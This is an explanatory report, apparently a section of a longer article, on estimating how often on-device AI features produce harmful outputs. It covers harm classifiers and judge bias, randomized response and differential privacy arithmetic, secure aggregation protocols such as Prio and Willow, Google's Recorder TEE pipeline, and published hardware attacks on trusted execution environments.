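A developer might watch for changes in the flagged rate instead of estimating the absolute rate of harm. If harmful outputs doubled from 1 to 2 in 10,000, the flagged rate would rise from about 1.009 to 1.018 percent. With many millions of outputs, that rise would stand out from random variation, but only if the false-positive rate stayed constant.

A model update can break that assumption. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) studied small classifiers that work from a language model's internal activations. They kept each classifier and its threshold fixed and replaced the language model with an updated version. In the worst case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01 to 15.12 percent, although the classifier still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost as well as before. A developer watching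 the flag count would have seen it jump about fifteenfold with no increase in harm. A guard that works from text should be less affected, but an update that changes the model's writing style could still shift its error rates.

Comparing two models is risky for a similar reason, because a judge's error rates can differ between them. Lee and colleagues show that their correction still works when the mix of outputs changes, as long as the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is really correct. Under that condition, one labelled sample could be reused for every model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this reuse on biology questions. He measured sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. For one judge, it was 0.18 on one model's answers and 0.53 on another's. Reusing the correction across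 models could even make the worse model look better, with high apparent confidence. A company that ships a new version therefore needs new labels for it.

### Harms that the classifier misses

The number of flags does not show how many harmful outputs the classifier misses. In the example, 100 harmful outputs and 90 percent sensitivity produce 90 correct flags. But 1,000 harmful outputs and 9 percent sensitivity would also produce 90, and the total number of flags would differ by only nine in about 10,000. If the training data contained no garbled medication instructions, the classifier might miss nearly all of them, and the number of flags would barely change even if the instructions were injuring people.

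How much a labeled sample helps depends on which outputs people label. If they check 1,000 randomly chosen flagged outputs, they will find about nine real harms. Multiplying that share by the fraction of all outputs that are flagged gives about 0.9 caught harms per 10,000 outputs. The estimate is rough because it rests on only nine cases, but it doesn't depend on the false-positive rate and takes far fewer than five million labels.

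This estimate is a minimum because it leaves out the harmful outputs the classifier missed. To measure those, people would have to label outputs that the classifier passed, and only about 1 in 99,000 of those is harmful. If they checked 10,000 and found no harm, the rate of missed harm could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, which is three times the true rate of all harm in the example.

User reports can fill part of this gap. If a report includes the output and someone confirms that the output is harmful, the developer can use it as a labeled example to test the classifier. If the classifier fails to flag eight out of ten such outputs, its sensitivity is well below 90 percent, at least for harms that people notice. To label any other sample, someone has to read private text, so a company would probably need volunteers who agree to share their outputs.

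### Is this surveillance?

A detector that inspects private text and reports to a company could become a surveillance tool. Critics made this argument about Apple's August 2021 plan to find child sexual abuse images in photos uploaded to iCloud. The software would have compared each photo with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. Human reviewers would have checked the matches, and Apple would have reported confirmed ones to the authorities, according to Cult of Mac.

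Fourteen researchers responded that October in *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), arguing that such client-side scanning creates serious security and privacy risks for everyone. In the journal version, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2024) contrast this scanning with antivirus software, which also scans a device but protects its owner. They argue that only policy decisions would prevent governments from extending the search to other material, and that a software update could extend it from images to text or voice. In *Bugs in our pockets?*, Anderson expected governments to request searches for missing children first and for photos of the Dalai Lama later.

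Apple dropped its plan to scan photos for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in late 2022. In a 2023 letter quoted in TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning*, it wrote that scanning for one type of content "opens the door for bulk surveillance". Apple had earlier said that it would refuse demands to widen the search, and the writer Nick Heer pointed out the reversal in a comment reproduced in *Apple Abandons CSAM Scanning*. Mehrotra (2026) reported in *Apple will check your public iCloud links for harmful content* that the company now plans to check content that people share through public iCloud links, with an exception involving its Advanced Data Protection setting.

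A harm classifier for model outputs looks for the developer's mistakes rather than the user's crimes. But outputs also reveal a lot about the person who asked for them. A self-harm flag, for example, suggests that the phone's owner was talking about suicide. A trained classifier is also easier to extend to new kinds of content than Apple's plan, which could find only close copies of known images. Meta's guard sorts text into 14 categories of harm, and an update could add more.

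One reply is that the detector need not report anything. Apple's Communication Safety feature hides nude images on children's devices. Even so, iOS 27 extended it to gore and violence, according to Rijo (2026) in *Explaining Communication Safety*. The UK also plans a law that would require Apple and Google to stop children from taking, sending or viewing nude images on their phones and tablets, according to Mendes (2026) in *Apple faces new UK rules over nude images on children's iPhones*. A detector that never reports can warn the user, but the developer learns nothing from it. Sending only a total across many phones would be a compromise, provided that the system hides each phone's contribution.

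Developers can also publish the classifier, as Meta, Na and the LiteLMGuard team did, so that outsiders can test what it flags. This addresses much of Abelson and colleagues' complaint that users can't predict or audit what a scanner searches for. Open testing would have been much harder for Apple's photo plan, because possessing the underlying images is illegal in many countries. Outsiders would still need a way to confirm that phones run the published version, and anyone planning misuse could practice evading it.

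The remaining reply is to let the user decide. Apple's plan let people avoid scanning by not backing up their photos to iCloud, but Abelson and colleagues still considered the plan's limits largely illusory. A harm detector could give users more control by showing them each flag and asking whether to send it. This would help with the main weakness of the report button, because people who hadn't noticed an error would be prompted to look again. But fewer than 1 in 100 flagged outputs would be harmful, so many users would soon turn the prompts off.

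## How can deliberately noisy answers reveal how often a model fails?

A phone can contribute to a count of failures without revealing whether its own model failed. Its software reports whether a failure occurred, but is programmed to send the wrong answer at random, with a probability that the company knows. One phone's answer is weak evidence about that phone, but across millions of phones the company can correct for the known rate of wrong answers and estimate how many had a failure.

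The idea, called randomized response, comes from survey research in the 1960s. *RAPPOR* (Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova, 2014) adapted it for Google's Chrome browser and illustrates it with the question "Are you a member of the Communist party?" Each respondent secretly flips a coin. On tails they answer truthfully, and on heads they flip again and answer yes or no according to the second flip. On average 75 percent of the answers are true, and anyone who answered yes can say the answer came from the coin.

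### What ε promises

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that one person's data barely changes the published result. Suppose a company publishes the number of phones on which a model gave dangerous advice. If the number is differentially private, someone who sees it learns very little about any particular phone. A parameter called epsilon (ε) sets the strength of this guarantee, and a smaller ε means more privacy and more noise.

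Formally, let *M* be a randomized procedure, and let *x* and *x′* be two datasets that differ only in one person's data. *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible results:

Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*x′*) ∈ *S*]

At ε = 1, e^ε is about 2.7, so changing one person's data can make a result at most 2.7 times as likely. If an attacker thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a phone's owner received content about self-harm, seeing the result can raise that estimate to at most about 2.7 in 10,000. At ε = 4 the limit is about 1 in 180, and at ε = 8 it is 23 percent. Erlingsson and colleagues found values from 0.01 to 10 in the literature, so a user can conclude very little from the words "differentially private" unless the company also publishes ε.

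In local differential privacy, each device adds noise to its answer before sending it, so the company never holds the true answers. The inequality then applies to two possible true answers from a single phone. Central differential privacy, which adds noise once to the combined total, is far more accurate but needs a way to combine the answers safely.

### One noisy bit from each phone

The simplest question for a phone has a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the harm classifier flagged a particular output. The phone sends the true answer with probability *p* and the opposite answer with probability 1 − *p*. A "yes" is therefore *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) times as likely from a phone with a flag as from one without. Setting that ratio equal to e^ε gives:

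*p* = e^ε ÷ (1 + e^ε)

At ε = 1 the phone sends the true answer 73.1 percent of the time. The coin-flipping survey, with *p* = 0.75, has an ε of ln 3, or about 1.1.

Now let *r* be the true share of phones with a flag. The company expects the share of "yes" answers, *Y*, to be *rp* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *p*), which equals (1 − *p*) + *r*(2*p* − 1). Solving for *r* gives the estimate:

estimated *r* = (*Y* − (1 − *p*)) ÷ (2*p* − 1)

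This is Rogan and Gladen's correction again, with sensitivity and specificity both equal to *p*. With a harm classifier, a small mistake about the false-positive rate ruined the estimate. Here the company chose the error rate itself and knows it exactly, so only random variation remains. With *n* phones, the standard error of the estimate is:

√(*Y*(1 − *Y*) ÷ *n*) ÷ (2*p* − 1)

*Local Pan-Privacy for Federated Analytics* (Feldman, McMillan and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that anyone can reproduce the output of any ε-private method for a single bit by further processing a randomized response. No such method can therefore extract more information than randomized response from the same phones at the same ε.

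### What a million phones can detect

Suppose a harm affects one in 10,000 users, or 100 out of a million, and every phone detects it perfectly. With ε = 1, the company would expect 268,941 "yes" answers if nobody had been harmed. The 100 harmed users raise that to 268,987. But the number of "yes" answers typically varies by about 443 in either direction by chance, so the company can't notice 46 extra answers.

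The standard error is about 0.1 percentage points, roughly ten times the true rate of 0.01 percent. The company therefore could not tell 100 harmed users from none, and would struggle to tell 100 from 1,000.

The company needs answers from about 830 million phones for a rate of 1 in 10,000 to equal three standard errors. Even then, the estimate would fall below that threshold half the time. A 95 percent chance of exceeding it takes about two billion phones. If all 140 million devices with Gemini Nano took part, the smallest rate equal to three standard errors would be about 2.4 in 10,000, or 34,000 harmed users.

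The results depend heavily on ε:

| ε | Chance of a true answer | Standard error with 1 million phones (percentage points) | Phones needed to detect 1 in 10,000 at three standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.0 | 90 billion |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 0.20 | 3.5 billion |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.096 | 830 million |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.043 | 160 million |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.014 | 17 million |

Raising ε from 1 to 4 cuts the number of phones needed by a factor of almost 50, but it lets an attacker learn much more from each answer. Detecting a harm that is ten times rarer takes a hundred times as many phones. At ε = 1, detecting a harm that affects one user in 100,000 would take 83 billion phones, or about ten for every person on Earth.

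Erlingsson and colleagues give even less encouraging numbers for RAPPOR. At ε = ln 3, it needs a million reports to detect a value with a frequency of 1 percent, 100 million for 0.1 percent and 10 billion for 0.01 percent. Randomized response with a single yes-or-no question would need about 675 million for 0.01 percent. RAPPOR needs more because it uses a noisier scheme and searches for many possible values at once, which requires a stricter threshold to avoid false discoveries.

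Noisy answers work much better for common signals. For example, an update might raise the share of rewrites that users undo from 5 to 8 percent. If each phone reports whether its user undid the latest rewrite, with noise at ε = 1, the difference would reach three standard errors with about 20,000 phones on each version.

Removing the deliberate noise recovers the rate at which the classifier flags outputs, which still includes the classifier's own errors. The choice of question can make these errors much worse. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless outputs and a phone checks 50 outputs a week. If the company asks whether the classifier flagged anything that week, the answer before noise is added will be "yes" for about 40 percent of phones with no harmful output. Asking about one randomly chosen output keeps that share at 1 percent but misses any harm in the other 49.

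### Asking the same phone again

A company that wants to follow a model over time has to keep asking the same question. If a phone adds fresh noise to each answer, anyone who can link its answers can average the noise away as they accumulate. Erlingsson and colleagues give the example of a respondent in the coin-flipping scheme who answers the same question 100 times and says "yes" 75 times. The chance that the true answer is "no" is about 1.4 in 10²⁴.

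Companies can limit this with a privacy budget, the total ε they allow for each person. The ε values of separate answers add up, so a weekly question at ε = 1 reaches a total of 52 over a year, which gives no meaningful protection. To keep the yearly total at 1, a company could ask each weekly question at ε = 1/52, but with a million phones the standard error of each weekly estimate would be 5.2 percentage points.

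Dividing the phones into 52 groups and asking each group once a year at ε = 1 would work better. Each weekly estimate would come from only about 19,000 phones, but its standard error would fall to 0.69 percentage points. That is still far too large to detect a harm affecting one user in 10,000, but the estimates could reveal a sudden failure that affects several percent of phones.

RAPPOR instead has the browser randomize its true value once, store the noisy result and use it for all later reports about that value. No matter how many reports someone collects, they can learn only the stored noisy result. But if the browser sent that result unchanged each time, it could be used to track the user, so the browser also adds fresh noise to each report.

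This works well for a homepage that rarely changes, but the true answer to whether a model failed this week can change every week. Erlingsson and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee weakens when a person's successive values are related, and suggest spreading the privacy budget over time. They also warn that someone with several devices may take part several times without realizing it. A person with an iPhone, an iPad and a Mac could use three privacy budgets at once.

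The device itself also poses a risk. A phone that sends its answer at the end of the week has to store whether the classifier flagged anything until then, and a family member or abusive partner with access to the phone might find that record. Feldman and colleagues at Apple study this problem, using a public library computer as an example. In their setting, each device records whether an event, such as an app crash, happened at least once over a period, and must hide that record from someone who repeatedly inspects its memory.

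Protecting the record with noise alone provably increases the error by a factor of about √*T* over *T* time steps, so a phone that updated its record after each of 100 outputs would give roughly ten times the error. To avoid this, the phone can encrypt the record with a public key, while the private key needed to read it stays off the phone. The phone can refresh the encrypted record after each step so that an intruder can't tell whether an event has occurred. This approach increases the error by at most a constant factor. It could protect a flag for a harmful output in the same way as a record of a crash.

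### Harms that nobody listed in advance

A yes-or-no question requires the company to know what it is looking for. It can offer a list of categories instead, but a longer list adds more noise. Suppose each phone chooses among 15 options, the 14 categories in Meta's guard model and "none". Under the standard extension of randomized response, a phone at ε = 1 sends its true category only 16 percent of the time. With a million phones, the standard error for a rare category is 0.23 percentage points, more than double that for a yes-or-no question.

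RAPPOR can also handle text, such as a web address, that isn't on a list set in advance. The browser turns the text into a pattern of ones in a short string of bits, called a Bloom filter, and randomizes every bit. The company then computes the pattern for each text it suspects and tests whether that pattern appears in the combined reports more often than chance would produce. It can also test new candidates on old reports, so a company that learned about a fault in March could check whether January's reports already contained it, provided the phones had encoded something that identified the fault.

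In one of two real-world tests of this method, the Google team collected 186,792 reports about the programs running on 10,133 Windows computers and looked for a malicious program called BADAPPLE.COM. The team estimated that it accounted for 2.6 percent of the reports, about four standard errors above zero. RAPPOR detected only nine other programs, all common Windows tasks. Each computer contributed about 18 reports on average, so its total privacy loss could be much higher than the ε of about 1.07 for one report.

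The other problem was malicious software that changes people's homepages in Chrome. With about 14 million opted-in respondents, RAPPOR identified 31 unexpected homepage domains, some of which people may have chosen themselves. A domain had to appear on about 14,000 browsers before the analysis could find it. These cases show that noisy reports can reveal harm in the field, as long as the harm is common and leaves a clear, repeatable trace. Two people who receive dangerous medical advice will probably see different words, so their reports won't match.

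*Building a RAPPOR with the Unknown* (2015) extends the method to values that the analyst doesn't know in advance, which removes the need for a list of candidates. Apple's *Differentially Private Heavy Hitter Detection using Federated Analytics* describes a way to find the most frequent words over several runs and tests it on Reddit data. Both methods could help a company find a new fault that affects many people in the same way. For example, the most frequent words in flagged outputs might show that the summaries keep going wrong on election results.

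### What Apple already counts

Apple uses noisy answers for its AI features, but it says their purpose is to learn about usage trends and improve its models, not to detect harm. According to MacRumors' *Here's How Apple is Working to Improve Apple Intelligence* (2025), Apple does this because its approach to privacy has made it hard to collect enough training data.

Apple uses one of the methods for Genmoji, custom emoji that users create by typing a description. It randomly polls devices whose owners share Device Analytics to find out whether a particular prompt fragment has been used on them. A device may send the true answer or a random one that points to a different fragment or to no match. The reply includes no IP address or identifier that Apple could link to an account. Apple sets the noise so that it can discover a term only if hundreds of people use it. It uses the popular prompts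 to test how well its models handle typical requests, such as "dinosaur in a cowboy hat".

Apple's description gives neither ε nor the number of devices, so "hundreds" is hard to interpret. With simple randomized response at ε = 1, three standard errors would be about 290 users if 10,000 devices replied and 2,900 if a million did. At ε = 4, the figure for a million devices would be about 410 users. Apple may be polling small groups, using a higher ε or relying on the protection of combining anonymous replies.

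Whole emails are too long and varied for this kind of polling, so Apple uses synthetic messages instead. A language model writes many messages on different topics, such as an invitation to play tennis. Apple converts each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents features such as language, topic and length. It sends the embeddings to a small number of devices whose users have opted in. Each device compares them with a few recent emails and picks the closest synthetic message. It then sends Apple a noisy vote for that message, while the real emails stay on the device. Apple learns which messages get the most votes and can write variations on them for another round, for instance by replacing tennis with soccer.

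Apple can already use the resulting messages to help detect harm indirectly, by running its summarization model on them in the laboratory and looking for errors. This makes testing more like real use. But the voting favors common topics, so a letter about a rare drug is unlikely to be represented.

In 2025 Apple planned to extend the polling to Image Playground, Image Wand, Memories Creation, Writing Tools and Visual Intelligence. Under its broader privacy text from September 2026, Apple may collect aggregated trends, "including about the content processed by Apple Intelligence", from people who share Device Analytics. The stated purpose is still to improve the features, with no mention of detecting harm. According to Apple's *Device Analytics & Privacy*, people can review the analytics data in their settings.

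Apple also collects actual content from users through a separate opt-in. People could already share audio and transcripts from Siri, Dictation and Translate, but in 2025 Apple said it did not train its foundation models on users' private data or interactions. *iOS 27 adds new opt-in setting for sharing data* (Miller, 2026) reports that since 14 September 2026, people who turn on Siri AI have had to choose between "Share Audio and Text" and "Not Now", and that Apple now also uses what they share to improve those models. *Opting Into Training Siri AI and Apple Foundation Models* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report that human reviewers may examine the data.

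According to Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, users who opt in share what they say to Siri, Dictation and Translate, along with their conversation history if they use the Siri app. A reviewer could recognize a single dangerous answer in this material, which is impossible with noisy votes. But the document doesn't list notification summaries or Writing Tools, and users who opt in may use Siri differently from those who don't.

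### What a harm version would ask

Apple could adapt its polling to measure failures instead of prompt fragments. A phone would run a classifier on one randomly chosen summary to check whether it contradicted the original message, then send only a noisy yes or no. Apple could compare the estimated failure rate across model versions and languages, though the estimate for each subgroup would have a larger standard error because it would come from fewer phones.

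The synthetic-message method could show what kind of failure was happening. Apple could write example messages and pair each with a faulty summary. One summary might drop the word "not", another might confuse two people, and a third might give the wrong dose of a medicine. Each phone with a flagged summary would vote for the most similar pair. Phones would also need a "none of these" option, because otherwise a new kind of failure would be counted as the most similar known one.

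However, an embedding that mainly represents topic, language and length might not distinguish these failures. For example, "take the tablets" and "do not take the tablets" have the same topic and almost the same length. Apple might learn that many bad summaries concern medicine without learning what was wrong with them. Developers would probably need embeddings trained to recognize types of error, and would have to test them on confirmed failures first.

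The result would also depend on phones following the protocol. A phone that sends fake answers is hard to identify because the protocol itself requires some wrong answers.

### Rare harms and single events

Collecting answers from more phones can help a company estimate the rate of a rare harm, but it can't reveal a single event, because differential privacy hides what happened to any one person. Suppose a model recommends a fatal dose to one user out of a million, and every phone answers at ε = 1. The affected phone has a 27 percent chance of sending "no". If it sends "yes", so do about 269,000 others. Either way, the company can't contact the person, retrieve the output or even establish that the event happened.

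A larger ε would make the event easier to find, but it would also weaken the privacy protection for everyone. Even an exact count showing that the event happened once would not include the conversation, which a user's report can include.

More severe failures don't produce a stronger signal either. In a count of phones with at least one flag, a phone adds one whether the model garbled a sports headline, recommended a fatal dose, or fed a user's delusions over weeks of conversation. The company could ask separately about the gravest harms, but those are usually the rarest, and each extra question uses up more of the privacy budget.

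## Can a server count harms without seeing anyone's data?

Randomized response loses most of its accuracy because every phone adds its own noise. In central differential privacy, the phones send true answers to a server, which sums them and adds noise only once, to the total, before anyone sees the result.

### Adding noise once

Changing one person's answer to a yes-or-no question changes the total by at most 1, so the noise only has to hide a difference of 1. The usual method draws the noise *z* from a Laplace distribution, whose density is (ε ÷ 2) × e^(−ε|*z*|). Shifting the total by 1 changes this density by a factor of at most e^ε, which is the most that differential privacy allows. The noise has a standard deviation of √2 ÷ ε, or about 1.4 at ε = 1, regardless of how many phones respond.

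Suppose again that a harm affects one user in 10,000 and that every phone detects it perfectly. Among a million users the company expects 100 cases, but the count typically varies by about √100 = 10 by chance. Adding the noise raises the uncertainty from 10 to about 10.1, so protecting privacy barely reduces accuracy. Detecting the harm at three standard errors takes about 110,000 phones, compared with 830 million for randomized response.

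With a million phones, the typical error in the count is:

| ε | Each phone adds noise | The server adds noise to the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10,000 phones | 14 phones |
| 1 | 960 phones | 1.4 phones |
| 4 | 140 phones | 0.4 phones |

Asking the same question repeatedly also becomes practical. If a company asks a million phones a question every week and keeps each person's total privacy loss for the year at ε = 1, the noise in each weekly count is about 74 phones, compared with about 52,000 under randomized response.

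Gboard, Google's Android keyboard, looks for new words that many people type. Google used to do this by adding noise to the data on each phone, but has switched to confidential federated analytics. Van Overveldt and Ramage (2025), in *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*, report that the old system took weeks and often found nothing new in languages with few users. Its privacy guarantee was also weak, at ε = 10 per device per day, which allows one person's data to make a result up to 22,000 times as likely. The new system found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days, at ε = ln 3 per device per week. Some of the improvement may come from reaching more devices.

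Central noise doesn't correct the classifier's errors, so the company would know the number of flags almost exactly but still not know the number of harms. An accurate total is more useful for tracking changes than for counting harms, provided the false-positive rate stays constant. Suppose 140 million phones each check one output with a classifier that catches 90 percent of harms and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless outputs. If the rate of harm doubled from 1 to 2 in 10,000 outputs, the total would rise by about 12,500 flags, while chance would change it by only about 1,200.

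To achieve this accuracy, a system has to combine the true answers before adding noise. If an ordinary company server did this, an employee or a hacker could get the answers, or a court could order the company to hand them over. Users would not have to trust the company as much if it used cryptography that never reveals an individual answer, or hardware that is supposed to lock out its own operator.

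### Sums that hide their parts

Secure aggregation is cryptography that lets a server compute a sum over many devices without seeing any single device's value. A common method hides each value with random numbers that cancel out in the sum. Suppose Ana's and Chloe's phones each flagged a harmful output and Ben's did not. Each pair of phones shares a secret random number from 0 to 99, called a mask, which one phone adds to its value and the other subtracts. All sums wrap around at 100, as hours do on a clock.

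| Phone | True answer | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | +37 (Ben), +85 (Chloe) | 23 |
| Ben | 0 | −37 (Ana), +12 (Chloe) | 75 |
| Chloe | 1 | −85 (Ana), −12 (Ben) | 4 |

The server adds 23, 75 and 4 and gets 102, which wraps around to 2, the true total. Ana's 23 reveals nothing by itself, because her masks make every number from 0 to 99 equally likely.

If Chloe's phone loses its connection, the other two numbers add up to 98, which is meaningless because her masks no longer cancel. Phones therefore exchange backup key material in advance so that those still online can help the server remove the leftover masks. To do this, phones have to wait for one another. In an example from *Willow* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, 2024), phones check in at ten per second, so gathering 10,000 takes over 15 minutes, and some of the first may have gone offline by then.

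An exact total can still expose someone's answer. If a company adds up the answers from 1,000 phones and then repeats the sum without Ana's phone, the difference is her answer. The company could also group her phone with fake ones whose answers it already knows, then subtract those answers from the total. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024), an earlier Google design paper, describes this attack as a major challenge for secure aggregation. The total therefore needs noise as well. Each phone can add a small amount of noise before masking its answer, so that the combined noise is roughly what central differential privacy requires.

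Prio, a system from 2017, avoids the waiting by using two or more servers run by separate organizations. Ana's phone splits her answer of 1 into two random-looking shares, say 62 and 39, which add up to 101, or 1 after wrapping around at 100. It sends one share to each server. Each server adds up the shares it received from everyone and reveals only its own sum, and the two sums together give the total. *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Barnes, Cook and colleagues, 2026) specifies the modern version, Prio3, which protects individual answers as long as at least one server is honest. The servers can also check that a hidden answer is valid, so a phone can't send 1,000 when only 0 or 1 is allowed, although it can still send a false 0 or 1.

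The Prio3 specification is not yet finished. In August 2026 Barnes and colleagues were on draft 22, which they intend to publish as an informational document. *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026) describes the companion protocol that connects the phones and servers. Its working group had planned to submit it for publication in December 2023, but in October 2026 it was at draft 20, still waiting for a write-up and for another document it refers to.

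Prio3 works for any statistic that a company can express as a sum, including averages and histograms. It can't detect whether a model's summary is wrong, so the phone has to do that first, with whatever small classifier it can run.

### How Google analyzes Recorder transcripts

A larger model can do the judging on a server inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated part of the server whose memory the operator is not supposed to be able to read. When a program starts there, the chip takes a fingerprint of it and signs a statement, called an attestation, of which software is running. A phone can compare that fingerprint with the one for the published source code before it sends the server any data.

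Google applied this to on-device AI in Recorder, a Pixel app that transcribes and summarizes audio. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, October 2025) announced the system, and *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) gives the technical details.

Only people who have enabled "Improve for everyone" in the settings take part, and Google receives only a subset of their transcripts. The phone first gets an encryption key from a key management service, which itself runs in a TEE. After checking that a public log lists the service's software, the phone encrypts the transcript and attaches an access policy. The policy names the programs that may process the transcript, limits how often they may use it, and sets ε and a second parameter, δ, which is roughly the small chance that the ε guarantee fails.

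The key service gives a decryption key only to a program that is listed in the policy and can show through attestation that it is running in a TEE. Inside the TEE, a Gemma 3 4B model reads a single transcript and assigns it to a topic, such as a reminder or a business meeting. The software then resets the model so that nothing carries over to the next transcript. Another program counts the topics and adds noise to the counts, and Google receives only the noisy histogram.

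Engineers can freely change the question that Gemma answers, because the policy doesn't fix it and even a question designed to single out one person would produce only a noisy histogram. This would be valuable for detecting harm. If a journalist discovered on Monday that summaries were dropping the word "not", engineers could ask about that fault on Tuesday without updating any phones, as long as the phones were already uploading the summaries. They couldn't keep searching old data as they could with an ordinary log, because the keys expire and each upload can be used only a limited number of times.

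The system can also count labels that nobody listed in advance. It releases such a label only if the noisy count passes a threshold, because a label from only one person could identify them. If each person contributes one label, with ε = 1 and δ at one in 100 million, the threshold is about 19 people. An unexpected type of failure could therefore appear in the results after affecting a few dozen of the people whose data Google analyzed, as long as the model gave it the same label each time.

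To keep the noise small, the system has to limit how much each contributor can add to the counts. If an engineer doesn't set the limit, the software estimates one from part of the data, aiming for the 83rd percentile, and trims anything above it. This is sensible for measuring common use, but in a count of failures it would trim the most from the people with the most failures.

Phones check that the public log contains the policy, and anyone can look up the policy and trace the programs it names to their source code. But the log doesn't prevent Google from writing a bad policy. If Google published one with very little noise, someone outside the company would have to notice and object.

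### One upload or one user?

Lagzdin and Ramage describe the guarantee for the published histogram as "user-level ε = 1". Cheu and colleagues, writing about the same system, treat each upload as the unit of privacy. The two descriptions are equivalent if each user uploads once. But if a phone uploads one transcript a day and seven enter the same histogram, that user's guarantee weakens to ε = 7. One person's data could then make a result about 1,100 times as likely, compared with 2.7 times at ε = 1.

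Cheu and colleagues explain that giving each user a weekly guarantee requires scheduling the uploads carefully. Google may do this for Recorder, in which case both descriptions are correct. The team also planned to put a consistent ID inside the encrypted part of each upload, so the server could group a person's uploads before adding noise.

A user-level guarantee also needs a time period. Google specified a week for Gboard, but the Recorder announcement gives no period, so readers can't tell how quickly a user's total ε grows.

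### What Google has measured so far

Google's published result from Recorder is a distribution of topics, which shows what people record but not whether the app served them well. Lagzdin and Ramage wrote that a model inside the TEE could also rate the accuracy of Recorder's summaries. Tandon's *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* (June 2026) still listed such ratings as future work. At the time, Google was running the system only on ordinary processors, with Gemma 3 4B and batches of up to roughly 100,000 inputs. Tandon expected specialized AI chips to make more detailed analysis possible.

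A batch of that size could track common faults. If 5 percent of summaries contradicted their transcripts, the count would be about 5,000, and chance would move it by only about 70. But a harm that occurred in one summary out of 10,000 would appear only about ten times, and a judge that wrongly flagged 1 percent of good summaries would obscure those cases with about 1,000 false alarms.

The judge would also miss errors in the transcript itself. If Recorder transcribed "fifteen milligrams" as "fifty milligrams", a summary that repeated "fifty" would match the transcript. Catching that mistake would require the audio, which is more sensitive than the transcript and takes more computation to check.

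### A protocol that needs one message

*Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, May 2026) announced a system that combines TEEs with a new form of secure aggregation. Each phone sends a single message and doesn't have to wait for the others. The description closely matches Willow, the protocol by Bell-Clark and colleagues at Google.

In a simplified version of the protocol, each phone hides its answer by adding a random key. With the same three answers as before, Ana sends 1 + 37 = 38, Ben sends 0 + 12 = 12 and Chloe sends 1 + 80 = 81. The server adds these and gets 131, or 31 after wrapping around at 100. Each phone also sends its key, encrypted so that the server can add the keys without reading them. A small committee then helps the server decrypt only the sum of the keys, which is 129, or 29 after wrapping around. Subtracting 29 from 31 gives 2, the number of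 phones with a harmful output. The real protocol uses lattice-based cryptography, and Google's system adds differential privacy noise before the total becomes visible.

The committee can consist of ordinary phones that take turns. No single member can unlock anything, but if at least half of them worked with the server, they could expose individual answers. How Google chooses the members therefore matters, because a company could defeat the protection by filling the committee with phones it controlled. Willow assumes an honest majority but doesn't prescribe a method for selecting members.

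A dishonest server could also count Ana's message many times, so that her answer stood out in the total. One version of Willow protects against this by having a committee check that the server includes each phone at most once. Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2026), in *WillowFold*, found a gap in Willow's security proof and closed it in their own version. Their version also needs much less computation for the committee's check, which took under a second in a test for 8 million phones.

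Google plans to use the new system for SafetyCore, an Android service that supports on-device features for protecting people from unwanted content. Under this plan, the content stays on the phone, and Google collects aggregate metadata about how well the classifiers work. Gascón and Raykova write that engineers will be able to measure the "true positive" rate without seeing the material that triggered an alert.

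That claim depends on how the phone determines whether an alert was correct. A count of alerts doesn't show how many were correct, so the phone would need another signal, perhaps that the user dismissed a warning. Google hasn't specified what the metadata contains. Missed threats produce no alerts, so Google could learn that a classifier had become too sensitive without knowing how many threats it missed.

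These designs differ in what can read the user's text and in who has to be trustworthy:

| Method | What judges the text | What privacy depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Noise on each phone | The phone | The phone's software |
| Prio | The phone | At least one honest server |
| Willow | The phone | An honest majority of the committee |
| Recorder's system | A model on the server | The TEE and the company that made the chip |

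Gascón and Raykova's combined system is safer for computing sums, since an attacker who broke into the TEE would find only encrypted answers. It can't protect Recorder's transcripts this way, because Gemma has to read them in plain text. For now, a company that wants a better judge model than a phone can run must rely much more on the TEE's hardware.

### Attacks on the hardware

Recorder's system runs on AMD processors with SEV-SNP, a feature meant to protect a virtual machine even from the company operating the server. Researchers have found several ways around it. *StackWarp*, by Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (January 2026), presents a software attack that tampers with how a protected program runs. An announcement by the research center CISPA, also titled *StackWarp* (2026), lists five generations of AMD processors as affected.

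Two more attacks became public in November. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), Skyfall recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine. Mior let researchers read and change protected memory, and it worked in all 1,000 attempts on the one processor they tested. They also made a malicious virtual machine produce a signed attestation that described harmless software. If someone did this to a key service like Recorder's, phones could accept the signed attestation and encrypt their transcripts for the attacker. AMD had listed chip-level fixes for both attacks in August, but did not plan to give server makers the remaining firmware for Mior until December.

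Other attacks require physical access, but the equipment for them has become cheap. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built a device for under $1,000 that captures data moving to and from memory. They used it to extract attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines, which let them sign false attestations. They also extracted signing keys from inside a protected AMD machine. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, used parts costing $159 to make a server silently lose writes to its memory. Their device takes minutes to install, and the rest of the attack runs in software.

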